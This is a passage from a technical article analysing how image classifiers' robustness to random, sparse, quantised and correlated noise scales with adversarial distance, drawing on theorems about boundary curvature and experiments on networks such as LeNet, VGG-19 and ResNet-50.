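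The formula does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so with R = 1,000 r∗, noise of 45 r∗ always suffices for an image of any size. For the cap to reach √d r∗, R must be at least d r∗/2, or about 75,000 r∗ on a 224 × 224 colour image.

In the second example, the other class occupies the ball and the image lies outside it. A line through the image hits the ball only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path to the ball is at least about √(2r∗/R). A typical random line has a cosine of 1/√d, so it misses unless R exceeds roughly 2d r∗, which is about 300,000 r∗ here. About a third of random lines hit the ball at that radius, and half hit it at 660,000 r∗.

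A line that hits the ball does so at less than twice the distance at which it meets the tangent. Noise along a line that misses the ball never produces the other label, however strong. As this kind of curvature increases, the random-noise distance therefore becomes infinite for a growing share of directions, rather than increasing gradually.

In their 2015 experiments, Fawzi and colleagues left support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel out of their random-noise measurements. These classifiers, which score an image by its distances to training examples, often assign one class to "small pockets" and the rest of the space to the other class, so an image outside the pockets can have infinite random-noise robustness. Sutton and colleagues reach a related theoretical conclusion, that even a small margin between the data and the boundary can hide an adversarial weakness from tests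 with random perturbations.

The two examples differ in how sharply the boundary can bend. A ball of the other class can be any size, however near the image is. But if the boundary bends around the image, its radius of curvature at the nearest point has to exceed the distance to the boundary, as *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* notes. With a smaller radius, some other boundary point would be nearer. κ ignores the direction of the bend and treats both cases as equally harmful, although the ball raises random-noise robustness and a boundary that bends around the image lowers it.

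### The condition in numbers

The table gives the smallest permitted radius 1/κ, in multiples of the distance to the boundary, for an image with 150,528 dimensions. The second column gives the radius at which 95% of random subspaces reach a ball of the other class at all, calculated from the exact distribution of the projection. The third gives the radius the theorem requires for one pairwise boundary at δ = 0.05. The last gives the radius the corollary requires for the nearest class for its guarantee to hold with 95% probability on ImageNet.

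| m | 95% of subspaces reach the ball | Theorem, δ = 0.05 | Corollary, 1,000 classes, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 million | 820 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 76,000 | 370,000 | 2.0 million |
| 100 | 3,900 | 11,400 | 20,700 |
| 1,505 | 210 | 550 | 600 |

The last column needs a much smaller δ. With 1,000 classes the guaranteed probability is 1 − 4,008δ, which is negative at δ = 0.05 and positive only when δ is below 1/4,008, or about 0.00025. A 95% guarantee requires δ to be about 0.0000125. Reducing δ this far barely changes the permitted curvature for m = 1,505, but drastically lowers it for m = 1, because ζ₂ then grows as 1/δ².

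For an attacker confined to one per cent of the dimensions, the requirement looks moderate. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an adversarial distance r∗ of 0.09 on a ResNet-50, which makes the required radius of curvature, 550 r∗, about 50. The semi-random perturbation is only about 0.9 long, and over that length the boundary may deviate from its tangent by about 0.008.

For a single random direction, the required radius becomes 74 million. All possible images, with brightness values from 0 to 1, form a cube whose longest diagonal is 388. By Federer's formula, a boundary that meets this requirement can depart from its tangent by at most 0.001 over that whole diagonal, or about 1% of r∗. So for purely random noise, the theorem requires a boundary that is practically a hyperplane across all possible images.

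Most of that severity comes from requiring noise of a stated size to succeed in nearly all directions. About one random direction in twenty is so nearly parallel to the tangent that reaching the tangent along it takes more than 16√d times the adversarial distance. A ball must be enormous for those directions to hit it too. The theorem's figure is about eleven times the 77 million that they require. A factor of about four comes from the loose tail bound in ζ₂. The rest comes from the lemma, whose condition amounts to R ≥ 5r tan² θ, although a line already hits the ball when R is about 2r tan² θ.

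The lower limit, which explains why random noise is so weak, needs a much smaller radius. The theorem uses ζ₂ in both brackets, but for an image inside a ball, the distance to the boundary along a line only grows as the line tilts away from the shortest path, so the directions closest to that path reach the boundary soonest. This means ζ₁ can replace ζ₂ in the lower bracket and its curvature condition. At m = 1 and δ = 0.05, a radius of 72,000 r∗ is then enough for the same lower limit, 0.27√d, instead of 820 million r∗. This is close to the 75,000 r∗ at which the first sphere's cap equals √d r∗.

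The same change makes the result usable with 1,000 classes. If each pairwise boundary has a radius of at least 25,000 times its distance from the image, random noise must be at least 62 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, with at least 95% probability. The result still does not give the upper limit for a single random direction.

The corollary also sets its strictest requirement for the boundaries with the farthest non-exempt classes, which matter least. The required radius is proportional to the distance to each class, so a class ten times as far away as the nearest one needs a boundary with ten times the radius. At m = 1,505 and δ = 0.05, the exemption for distant classes begins at 15.2 r∗, and a class just inside that distance needs a radius of about 8,300 r∗.

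### Conditions that only concern the neighbourhood of an image

One NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues asked how anyone would know the curvature of a general classifier's boundary. Another objected that the theory assumes the curvature is well defined and small. Sampling the boundary cannot fully answer the first question. Aamari and colleagues analyse a natural estimator of the reach, which applies Federer's formula to every pair of sampled points and takes the smallest value. Because it leaves out all other pairs of points on the boundary, it can only overestimate the reach and so underestimate κ. They also prove that, without a limit on how abruptly the curvature changes, no estimator can be uniformly reliable with any number of samples, because a narrow fold could always lie undetected between them.

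The second objection applies to networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLU, whose boundaries have kinks. No ball fits into a kink from its inner side, so κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the kink is too shallow to affect robustness to noise.

The proof uses only the two balls that touch the boundary at x∗, so it requires much less than a bound on κ. The largest radius at which both balls fit there can replace 1/κ. A dent elsewhere then matters only if it cuts into one of the balls. Fawzi and colleagues add that weaker curvature conditions give similar bounds for known families of boundaries, such as unions of spheres.

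In 2018 Franceschi and colleagues replaced the balls with a pair of hyperplanes. They call a boundary locally approximately flat at x if, within a distance η of the image, it lies between two hyperplanes parallel to the tangent at x∗, one a distance γr∗ in front of the tangent and the other γr∗ behind it. All points in front of the first hyperplane keep the image's label, and all points behind the second have another label. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat out to η. For Euclidean noise, and with their own constants, the lower limit from the flat case is multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper limit by 1 + γ, provided that η is large enough to include the distance at which the noise crosses the boundary.

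This condition allows kinks, because any hyperplane through x∗ can replace the tangent. It only has to hold near the images of interest, and the results still hold if it is met for most of the noise instead of all of it. However, it does not allow a spherical boundary to bend more. For random noise, η has to be of order √d r∗, and a sphere stays between the hyperplanes over that distance only if its radius is at least about d r∗/(2γ), which is 750,000 r∗ when γ = 0.1.

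The allowance for a small share of the noise matters most when a boundary bends in only a few directions. Suppose the boundary is a cylinder with a radius of 1,000 r∗ in one direction and is straight in all the others. Its κ is the same as that of a sphere of that radius. A random line moves 388 r∗ sideways before it reaches the tangent, but only about r∗ of this movement is along the curved direction, so the boundary has typically drifted by 0.0005 r∗, compared with an estimated 75 r∗ on the sphere. The cylinder follows the √d relation almost perfectly although it violates the theorem's condition by a factor of 820,000. A large κ is therefore weak evidence that the relation fails, unless the boundary bends in a large share of its directions.

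### What the theorem leaves open about r∗

Even where its condition holds, the theorem only relates two distances, so it can hold for classifiers with a large r∗ as well as a small one. Measurements, rather than the proof, show that r∗ is small on real networks. The 2015 distinguishability bound does limit r∗, but only for particular families such as linear and quadratic classifiers.

In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) suggest that networks are unstable because they may classify images by faint cues that separate the classes in the data, whereas people rely on strong visual features. They call the effect of a network's depth and breadth on adversarial robustness an open problem.

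## Does the result hold for sparse, quantisation and correlated noise?

The theorems so far assume noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, but noise in real images often isn't. A faulty sensor may corrupt a few pixels heavily, while saving an image with fewer brightness levels changes every pixel by a small, bounded amount. The noise at each pixel can also depend on how bright the pixel is. In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues extended the √d relation to such cases, first for linear classifiers and then for boundaries that are approximately flat near the image.

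### Measuring robustness by the share of noise that changes the label

Because the average distance to a flat boundary along a random line is infinite, Franceschi and colleagues fix the noise level and count label changes instead. They draw v from a noise distribution, multiply it by a scale α, and define

r_ε = the smallest α at which label(x + αv) ≠ label(x) with probability at least ε.

A direction almost parallel to the boundary now counts as one that leaves the label unchanged. The share ε must be below one half because half of all noise points away from a flat boundary. Most of the experiments use ε = 1.5%.

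More recent work often fixes the noise level and limits the share of label changes instead. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives such a definition, with the permitted share required to be below one half.

### Uniform noise in an ℓp ball

The p-norm of a vector v is (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p). It is the Euclidean length for p = 2, the sum of the absolute entries for p = 1 and the largest absolute entry for p = ∞. Franceschi and colleagues draw noise uniformly from the vectors with a p-norm of at most 1. For p = ∞, each entry is independent and uniform between −1 and 1, which is a common model of quantisation error. For p = 1, some entries are much larger than the rest. Franceschi and colleagues use this to model sparse, salt-and-pepper noise, although almost every entry changes at least slightly.

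They compare this noise with an adversary that minimises the same norm. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the adversarial distance is

r∗_p = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_p′, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

If the limit is on the largest change to any entry (p = ∞), the adversary shifts every entry by the same amount, so its strength depends on the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. If the limit is on the total change (p = 1), the adversary does best by changing only the entry with the largest absolute weight, so its strength depends on ‖w‖_∞.

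For small enough ε, their theorem for two classes states that

ζ₁(ε) · d^(1/p) ‖w‖_p′/‖w‖₂ ≤ r_p,ε / r∗_p ≤ ζ₂(ε) · d^(1/p) ‖w‖_p′/‖w‖₂.

Here ζ₁ = C√ε and ζ₂ = 1/√(c − √(c′ε)), where C, c and c′ are universal constants. The proof uses the fact that the standard deviation of w·v is of order ‖w‖₂/d^(1/p) for every p. Markov's inequality, applied to (w·v)², gives the lower limit by showing that w·v is rarely much larger than this. The Paley–Zygmund inequality gives the upper limit by showing that w·v reaches this order often enough.

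The table gives the factor d^(1/p) ‖w‖_p′/‖w‖₂ for a 224 × 224 colour image and three kinds of weights.

| Noise | Factor | One nonzero weight | Random weights | Weights of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | d ‖w‖_∞/‖w‖₂ | 150,528 | about 1,900 | 388 |
| p = 2 | √d | 388 | 388 | 388 |
| p = ∞ | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | 1 | about 310 | 388 |

With random weights, the factor is of order √d for every p above 1. For p = 1 it is about √(2d ln d), or about 4.9√d on these images, because the largest of d random weights is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one. A classifier that depends on a single pixel has a factor of 1 for p = ∞, so random noise is nearly as effective as adversarial noise.

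These differences come from the adversary rather than the noise. Substituting the formula for r∗_p into the theorem cancels ‖w‖_p′ and leaves

r_p,ε ≈ constant × d^(1/p) r∗,

where r∗ is the ordinary Euclidean adversarial distance. Noise with a p-norm of d^(1/p) r∗ has entries of typical size r∗ and a Euclidean length of about √d r∗, whatever the value of p. So for a linear classifier, all these kinds of noise need roughly the same Euclidean length to change the label. The one-pixel classifier gets a factor of 1 only because an adversary limited by the largest change gains nothing from the pixels that the classifier ignores.

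### Gaussian noise with correlated pixels

The second family of noise is Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ, which specifies how strong the noise is at each entry and how the entries vary together. Scaling Σ to have trace 1 makes the average squared length of v equal to 1. For a linear classifier, the ratio of r_Σ,ε to r∗ is then of order

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂.

For a single hyperplane, the ratio is exactly this factor divided by z, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. At ε = 1.5%, z is 2.17, so the ratio is 0.46 times the factor. The theorem's limits on this multiplier are 0.35 and 1.13.

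The factor is 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of the noise's variance that lies along n, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. White noise has the same variance in every direction, so ρ = 1/d and the factor is √d. If 1% of the variance lies along n, the factor is 10 for images of any size. The factor falls to 1 when all the variance lies along n, and the noise never changes the label when none of it does.

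Correlation therefore makes no difference on average when n is random relative to the noise. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the factor is then close to √d unless the noise is confined to very few directions. For noise spread evenly over k entries of a 224 × 224 colour image, their bound puts the factor between 0.71√d and 1.22√d with 95% probability once k reaches about 880. About 40 entries are enough if the exact distribution is used instead of the bound. Heavy noise on 40 randomly chosen entries should therefore have roughly the same effect as faint noise of the same length on all 150,528.

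### Boundaries that are flat only near the image

Both results extend to a boundary that is locally approximately flat. Out to a distance η, such a boundary stays between two parallel hyperplanes, which here lie (1 − γ)r∗_p and (1 + γ)r∗_p from the image. All distances, including the one used to find the nearest boundary point, are now measured in the p-norm, so a boundary can meet the condition for one kind of noise but not another.

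For uniform noise, the theorem replaces w with the gradient of f at the nearest boundary point. The proof treats each of two hyperplanes as the boundary of a linear classifier, which gives the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ in the theorem's limits. The label cannot change before the noise crosses the nearer hyperplane and must have changed once it crosses the farther one. This argument works only if η is at least the upper limit on the noise level.

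Gaussian noise needs slightly wider limits because its length has no maximum. The theorem uses ζ₁ at ε/2 and ζ₂ at 3ε/2, and η must be larger by a factor of 1 + 8 Tr(Σ²) ln(4/ε), which is practically 1 for white noise. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 1.5%, the boundary must stay between the hyperplanes out to about 500 r∗ on a 224 × 224 colour image. If the boundary is flat, noise that changes the label 1.5% of the time is only about 180 r∗ long.

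Franceschi and colleagues did not estimate γ or η for any network. Their direct evidence is a few cross-sections of the boundary of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, which look almost straight along random directions. These directions are the relevant ones for random noise, but a few pictures can't establish how often the condition holds.

### Tests on a linear classifier and on VGG-19

Their main experiments test a formula for the noise level in terms of p, d and r∗_p:

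r_p,ε ≈ ζ₀ √d (Γ((2p − 1)/(2p − 2))/√π)^(1 − 1/p) r∗_p.

The formula assumes random weights and includes a constant, ζ₀, which was fitted on a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 84% accuracy. For each p and each of 1,000 test images, the measurement was the smallest ball in which 1.5% of the noise samples changed the label. With ζ₀ = 0.72, the formula closely matched the measurements for every p tested.

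They then applied the formula to VGG-19, using 200 ImageNet images per value of p and DeepFool's estimates of r∗_p. They kept the constant at 0.72 instead of refitting it, so this tested the formula's predictions for a deep network. The predictions again matched the measurements.

The match is only approximate, however. For p = 2, the formula gives 0.51√d, and the exact value for one hyperplane is 0.46√d. For p = ∞ and random weights, it gives 0.41√d, and the exact value is 0.64√d. An error of this size is easy to miss on the logarithmic axis of their linear-classifier plot, which covers four powers of ten. Most of the variation across p comes from the factor d^(1/p), which on MNIST falls from 784 at p = 1 to 1 at p = ∞ only because the norms use different units.

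DeepFool may also have overestimated r∗. On a ResNet-50, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found perturbations less than a third as long as DeepFool's. If DeepFool overestimated r∗ on VGG-19 by the same factor, the true ratio for p = 2 would be about 1.8√d, roughly four times the value for a single flat boundary. The experiment therefore supports the order of magnitude, √d, but not the constant.

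The number of classes mattered less than the theory allows. For L classes, the multi-class theorem replaces ε with ε/(L − 1) in the lower limit, which makes the limit about 32 times weaker for 1,000 classes. A sharper version for p above 1 depends on ln(3/ε) instead of √ε and weakens by only a factor of 1.5. In the experiments, the two-class lower limit held without any correction for the number of classes.

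### Quantisation and brightness-dependent noise

Reducing the number of brightness levels rounds each entry by up to half the gap between levels. If the rounding errors behave like uniform noise, the formula for p = ∞ predicts the largest gap a classifier tolerates:

Δ = (2ζ₀/√π) √d r∗_∞, or about 315 r∗_∞ on a 224 × 224 colour image.

Suppose an adversary could change the label by shifting every entry by 0.1 of a brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The predicted gap between quantisation levels is then about 32, so eight quantisation levels, or 3 bits, should be enough to preserve the label.

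Franceschi and colleagues compared this prediction with the number of bits VGG-19 needed on 8,000 ImageNet images and found good agreement. Most images kept their label even under severe quantisation, for example to 3 bits. They adapted the quantisation levels to each image and applied dithering, so the errors were not exactly the uniform noise in the formula. The formula also gives the gap at which 1.5% of noise samples would change the label, but quantising an image produces only one pattern of errors. The formula should therefore overestimate the number of bits needed for most images.

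The last experiment added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to their brightness. All images received the same total noise, concentrated on a few pixels in dark images and spread over many in bright ones. At ε = 15%, the theory predicts a ratio between 0.5√d and 2√d regardless of how many pixels are white. On 30,000 ImageNet images, the ratio for VGG-19 roughly matched this prediction but could exceed 2√d for images with many white pixels.

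Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this happens because white pixels are often background, so the boundary's direction is not random relative to the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over a share q of the entries, and those entries contain a share s of the squared length of n, the factor is √(q/s) √d. For a single hyperplane at ε = 15%, the ratio exceeds 2√d when q is more than 4.3 times s, which means that white pixels have less than a quarter of the average squared weight. DeepFool's overestimate of r∗ cannot explain the excess, because it lowers the measured ratio. A boundary that bends away from the image could also raise the ratio, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

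### Later evidence

These tests used networks that were several years old in 2018. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained newer convolutional networks on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. They chose the noise levels by hand so that each kind of noise would harm an ordinary network about equally. On CIFAR, their maximum levels were 200 for p = 1, 5 for p = 2 and 0.15 for p = ∞. These correspond to Euclidean lengths of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.8, and the maximum levels for the other values of p above 1 correspond to lengths between 4.7 and 5.3. This fits the prediction that Euclidean length largely determines the effect of such noise, although they did not measure adversarial distances.

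Siedel and colleagues found that training on any of the other kinds of noise improved robustness to all of those kinds, but did not effectively improve robustness to salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random share of the entries to 0 or 1. At their maximum level, salt-and-pepper noise changes 12% of the entries and has a Euclidean length of roughly 11. It also pulls the image towards mid-grey on average, whereas the theory assumes noise with a mean of zero. The theoretical result for p = 1 is therefore not a reliable guide to noise that is truly sparse.

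Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tested local flatness more directly in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. For one linear boundary, an image keeps its label under white Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability Φ(r∗/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the Gaussian result of Franceschi and colleagues, solved for the probability instead of the noise level. With several classes, the formula also depends on the angles between the boundaries, which were far from perpendicular in practice. The result extends to other noise with independent entries, as long as a few entries don't dominate the sum w·v.

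They linearised a ResNet18 at each CIFAR-10 image and compared the predicted probability that a noisy copy would keep its label with the share of 10,000 noisy copies that did. The prediction was accurate for weak noise and less accurate as the noise grew. It improved when they linearised the network using an average over several noisy copies. In their analysis of quadratic boundaries, this averaging removes the error from bending that is equal in all directions, because such bending has the same effect on noisy copies as shifting the boundary. These tests are stricter than the theory requires, since a network's scores can be nonlinear even where its boundary is flat.

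The choice of norm also matters for the adversary. If an attacker may change only a random share m/d of the entries, each by at most a fixed amount, the linear formula predicts that the required change grows by a factor of d/m rather than √(d/m). With 1% of the entries, the change must be 100 times as large instead of 10. Godfrey and colleagues later confirmed this scaling on 10,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50, and on smaller networks.

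Robustness to noise should also improve when training increases the adversarial distance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved both noise and adversarial robustness. Training aimed at random noise did not improve adversarial robustness as much. This can happen even with flat boundaries, because average error under noise depends mainly on the images closest to the boundary, and noise training may move the boundary away from those images without moving it much for the rest.

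For correlated noise, the weak assumption is that the boundary's direction is random relative to the noise. If that were true, broad patches and fine grain of equal strength would do equal harm. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), earlier studies found that ordinarily trained networks are sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies (the broadest patterns), while adversarially trained ones are sensitive to low frequencies. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) divides Gaussian noise into ten frequency bands and reports that the lowest band affects all the tested models similarly, while the effect of higher bands depends on the training algorithm.

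The same unevenness appears in newer models that process both images and text. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), noise of constant variance reduced the accuracy of two InternVL models most at the frequencies where they were most sensitive to contrast. For noise of this kind, √d is at best a rough average, and a usable prediction requires knowing what share of the noise lies along the boundary's normal.

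## Do deep networks show the predicted ratio?

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) relation on trained networks in the same 2016 paper as their theorem. They used LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images and drew a new random subspace S for each image. They then searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, once within S and once without restriction. The subspaces had between one quarter and one hundredth as many dimensions as the image.

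For each network and subspace size they report

β = the average of √(m/d) · r∗(S)/r∗ over the images,

which is the mean of the scaled ratio from the flat-boundary analysis. If the boundary is flat and m is large, β should be close to 1. The table gives β with its standard deviation across images, and the exact values for a single hyperplane in the same number of dimensions.

| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | Hyperplane, d = 784 | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Hyperplane, d = 3,072 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet | Hyperplane, d = 150,528 |
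|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.003 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.007 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.03 ± 0.16 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.011 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.07 ± 0.24 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.02 ± 0.11 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.014 |
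| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.33 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.018 |

At one per cent of the dimensions, where the simple prediction is a ratio of 10, the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0.

### How the spreads compare with a hyperplane's

The large spread on MNIST comes mostly from the random choice of subspace, which accounts for about nine tenths of the measured variance because the subspace has only about eight dimensions at m/d = 1/100. The spread is therefore not a sign that the theory fits that network badly.

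On CIFAR-10, it accounts for only about half. On ImageNet, it accounts for about a tenth with VGG-F and a twentieth with VGG-19. These two networks have the smallest measured spreads in the last row, but they behave the least like a hyperplane, because with 1,505 random dimensions a hyperplane would give almost the same ratio for every image.

The averages also don't show how many images have ratios outside the theorem's limits for linear classifiers, which are 0.96 and 1.05 at m = 1,505 and δ = 0.05. If the measured ratios are roughly normally distributed, more than two in five images have ratios above the upper limit on either ImageNet network. Practically all the ratios fall within the limits for curved boundaries, which are about 0.84 and 1.52.

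### What could cause the differences

Mild bending of the boundary explains the CIFAR-10 results well. If the boundary near each image is a sphere of radius 850 r∗ that bends away from the image, the predicted means match all five measured means to within 0.01. The expected standard deviation at one per cent of the dimensions also rises from 0.13 to about 0.17, close to the measured 0.19, because the bending lengthens the longest perturbations most.

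The same explanation fits ImageNet less well. A sphere of radius about 1,350 r∗ would produce the measured mean of 1.04 at m/d = 1/100, but at m/d = 1/16 it would give 1.006, not the measured 1.02. The effect of the sphere's curvature grows roughly in proportion to d/m, so it should be more than six times as large at 1/100 as at 1/16. The measured excess over 1 only doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04, and the standard deviation roughly triples.

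Competition between several nearby classes lowers β, so it can't explain the means above 1 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it may explain why the MNIST means at 1/64 and 1/100 are below the hyperplane's. At m = 8, two equally near boundaries with perpendicular normals would give a β of 0.94 ± 0.19, compared with 1.11 ± 0.33 for a single hyperplane. If a third of the MNIST images had two such boundaries, the mean would be about right, but the spread would be about 0.30, so something else would have to widen it to the measured 0.34.

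The search for the shortest perturbation is another source of error. Overestimating the distance within S raises β, and overestimating r∗ lowers it. Errors in either distance that vary from image to image widen the spread of β. Fawzi and colleagues used a method similar to DeepFool for both distances. If the search did slightly worse inside a subspace than in the full space, the mean values of β would be a little above 1, and this excess wouldn't have to grow in proportion to d/m.

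How Fawzi and colleagues drew the subspaces could also affect the spread. A list of uniformly random directions spanning a quarter of ImageNet's dimensions contains 5.7 billion numbers. If they used a substitute that needed less memory, such as randomly chosen pixel entries, the spread would depend on how evenly the boundary's normal is distributed over the pixels. A normal concentrated on a minority of pixels would produce a wider spread even if the boundary were flat.

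### Errors that cancel

The adversarial distances may be much too long. If the search overestimated r∗ on VGG-19 as badly as DeepFool did on a ResNet-50, and the distances within subspaces were accurate, the true β would be above 3. A β of 1.04 therefore means that both distances are either nearly right or wrong by nearly the same factor.

The second possibility is realistic because of how DeepFool works. Suppose its first linear step changes the label, both in the full space and within S. For a score f with gradient w, the two steps have lengths |f|/‖w‖ and |f|/‖Pw‖, where P projects onto S. Their ratio is exactly the flat-boundary value, whatever the real boundary's shape, and DeepFool accepts both steps even if they go far past the boundary. Since DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations, part of the agreement may come from the method rather than the network.

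Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack would show how much DeepFool overestimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The LeNet result is the least doubtful, because DeepFool's perturbations are close to perpendicular to LeNet's decision boundary.

### Why a good average doesn't prove low curvature

Fawzi and colleagues took the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the boundaries have limited curvature κ. By the theorem, a small κ produces the ratio, but boundaries without a small κ can produce it too. This is because robustness in a random subspace depends mostly on how much the boundary bends on average over all directions near the image, while κ measures the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

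The cylinder in the earlier example violates the theorem's condition but still follows the relation, and a saddle can do the same. If the saddle bends towards the image in half of its directions and away from it by the same amount in the other half, the effects largely cancel for a random perturbation. Averaging over 1,000 images can cancel more of the effect, since some boundaries may bend towards their images and others away.

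The measurements also cover only a limited distance. At m/d = 1/100, the perturbation moves about 10 r∗ parallel to the boundary. A single random direction on ImageNet moves about 388 r∗, and at that distance the boundary's bending can be decisive even if it hardly matters at 10 r∗. The sphere of radius 1,350 r∗ is an extreme example. It gives β = 1.04 at m/d = 1/100, but practically no random line through the image would hit it.

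The experiment therefore provides little evidence about purely random noise on large images. Fawzi and colleagues only illustrate this case, using the cauliflower photograph. The illustration also includes a perturbation from a ten-dimensional random subspace, which is much fainter than the random noise. Averaging β at m = 1 would not have worked anyway, because its expected value is infinite even for a hyperplane.

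### Later measurements with purely random noise

Sutton and colleagues measured the purely random case, but they counted label changes instead of distances. Besides the ImageNet tests, they trained a separate two-class network for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing. For each image on which the attack had succeeded, they again drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times the adversarial length. At least one of these perturbations changed the label for about 41% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 57% of the Fashion MNIST ones (medians over several pairs of classes).

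They also proved a bound to compare this with. If the boundary is flat and at distance r∗, a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − r∗²/ρ²)^(d/2).

For ρ = 10 r∗ and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this is about one in ten million. At that rate, 2,000 attempts per image should have changed the label for at most 0.02% of the images, but they changed it for 41%. On Fashion MNIST, with 784 dimensions, the exact probability for a flat boundary is about one in 400, so 2,000 attempts should have succeeded on more than 99% of the images, but they succeeded on only 57%.

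Competing classes can't explain either result, because each network had only two classes. An overestimated adversarial distance could by itself explain the CIFAR-10 result. If the attack's perturbations were 1.6 times as long as necessary, a flat boundary would give the observed 41%.

An overestimate would make the Fashion MNIST result harder to explain, because it would put the random perturbations even further beyond the boundary. The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that the boundary bends away from many of these images, so random noise misses it. But at five times the adversarial length, 13% of the images changed label, and practically none would have with a flat boundary. The boundary therefore seems to bend away from some images, while others have overestimated distances or a boundary that bends towards them. A single average such as β would mix these cases.

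### Subspaces made of words and pixels

Real attackers rarely work in uniformly random subspaces. In the earlier example of words hidden in an image, Fawzi and colleagues varied only the intensity of each copy of a word. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d/m = 228 would correspond to about 660 copies.

They suggest that the theory approximately holds when a subspace has statistics close to those of a random one. The demonstration is compatible with this but doesn't test it, because it shows only one success and doesn't compare r∗(S) with r∗. Letters have broad strokes and sharp edges, and a network may be more or less sensitive to such shapes than to random noise. The difficulty of the attack depends on how much of the boundary's normal lies in the subspace. For a random subspace, the predicted share is about 1/15 of the normal's length, but any larger share would have made the attack easier.

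Godfrey and colleagues tested restricted attacks on a much larger scale in 2023. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, with accuracies of about 99%, 92% and 73%. They fixed a maximum perturbation size ε and counted how many images the network misclassified after the attack, instead of looking for the shortest perturbation. They attacked each image with 16 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds ε.

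The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 32 values of ε with 32 subspace dimensions, and those on ImageNet used eight of each with 10,000 images. Each image had its own subspace, usually a random selection of pixel entries. The researchers had to adapt the step size to the experiment because, with some standard settings, the perturbation never reached the permitted size, which would have made the attack look weaker than it was.

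For a fixed ε, attack success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. But this threshold depends on the range of ε, since the linear formula has no special point at 10%. More generally, the success curves for different m nearly coincide once ε is rescaled by the factor that the linear formula predicts. This held on all three networks, whether the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length or on the largest change to any entry.

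Godfrey and colleagues also drew uniformly random subspaces, as the theorem requires, but only on MNIST with the Euclidean limit. The results were similar to those with random pixels. This supports the ImageNet results, where they tested only pixel subsets, but MNIST is the easiest case.

Their result is good evidence for the exponent in √(d/m) and weaker evidence for the constant. They compared the curves by eye on plots that span a wide range of ε. A 4% shift, like the one in β for the VGG networks, would be hard to notice on such plots. The curves also describe whole sets of images, so they don't show whether the ratio holds for each image. Since the success rate includes images that the network misclassified without any attack, the ResNet50 curves start at about 27% instead of zero.

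On the other hand, the method does not estimate r∗, so it avoids dividing one possibly inaccurate distance by another. It also separates the linear explanation from a rival one based on how volume concentrates in high-dimensional spaces. According to Godfrey and colleagues, one analysis of that kind predicts that success under a Euclidean limit depends only on ε, but the measured curves clearly depended on the dimension of the subspace. The researchers do not call this a contradiction, because the analysis relies on a series of inequalities that might change with different approximations.

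The pattern did not hold when the limit applied to the sum of the absolute changes. The best linear attack then changes a single entry, so success depends on whether the random selection includes the entry with the largest weight or one close to it. The general formula predicts no dependence on m. On MNIST, the curves approached a common curve when the attacker controlled a large share of the entries, but not a small share. A correction that assumes normally distributed weights improved the match for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for medium-sized ones.

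On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success under this limit fell at the largest values of ε. A larger ε can't make the best attack worse, so the optimiser probably failed to find it, and we can learn little about the networks from these results.

### Newer networks

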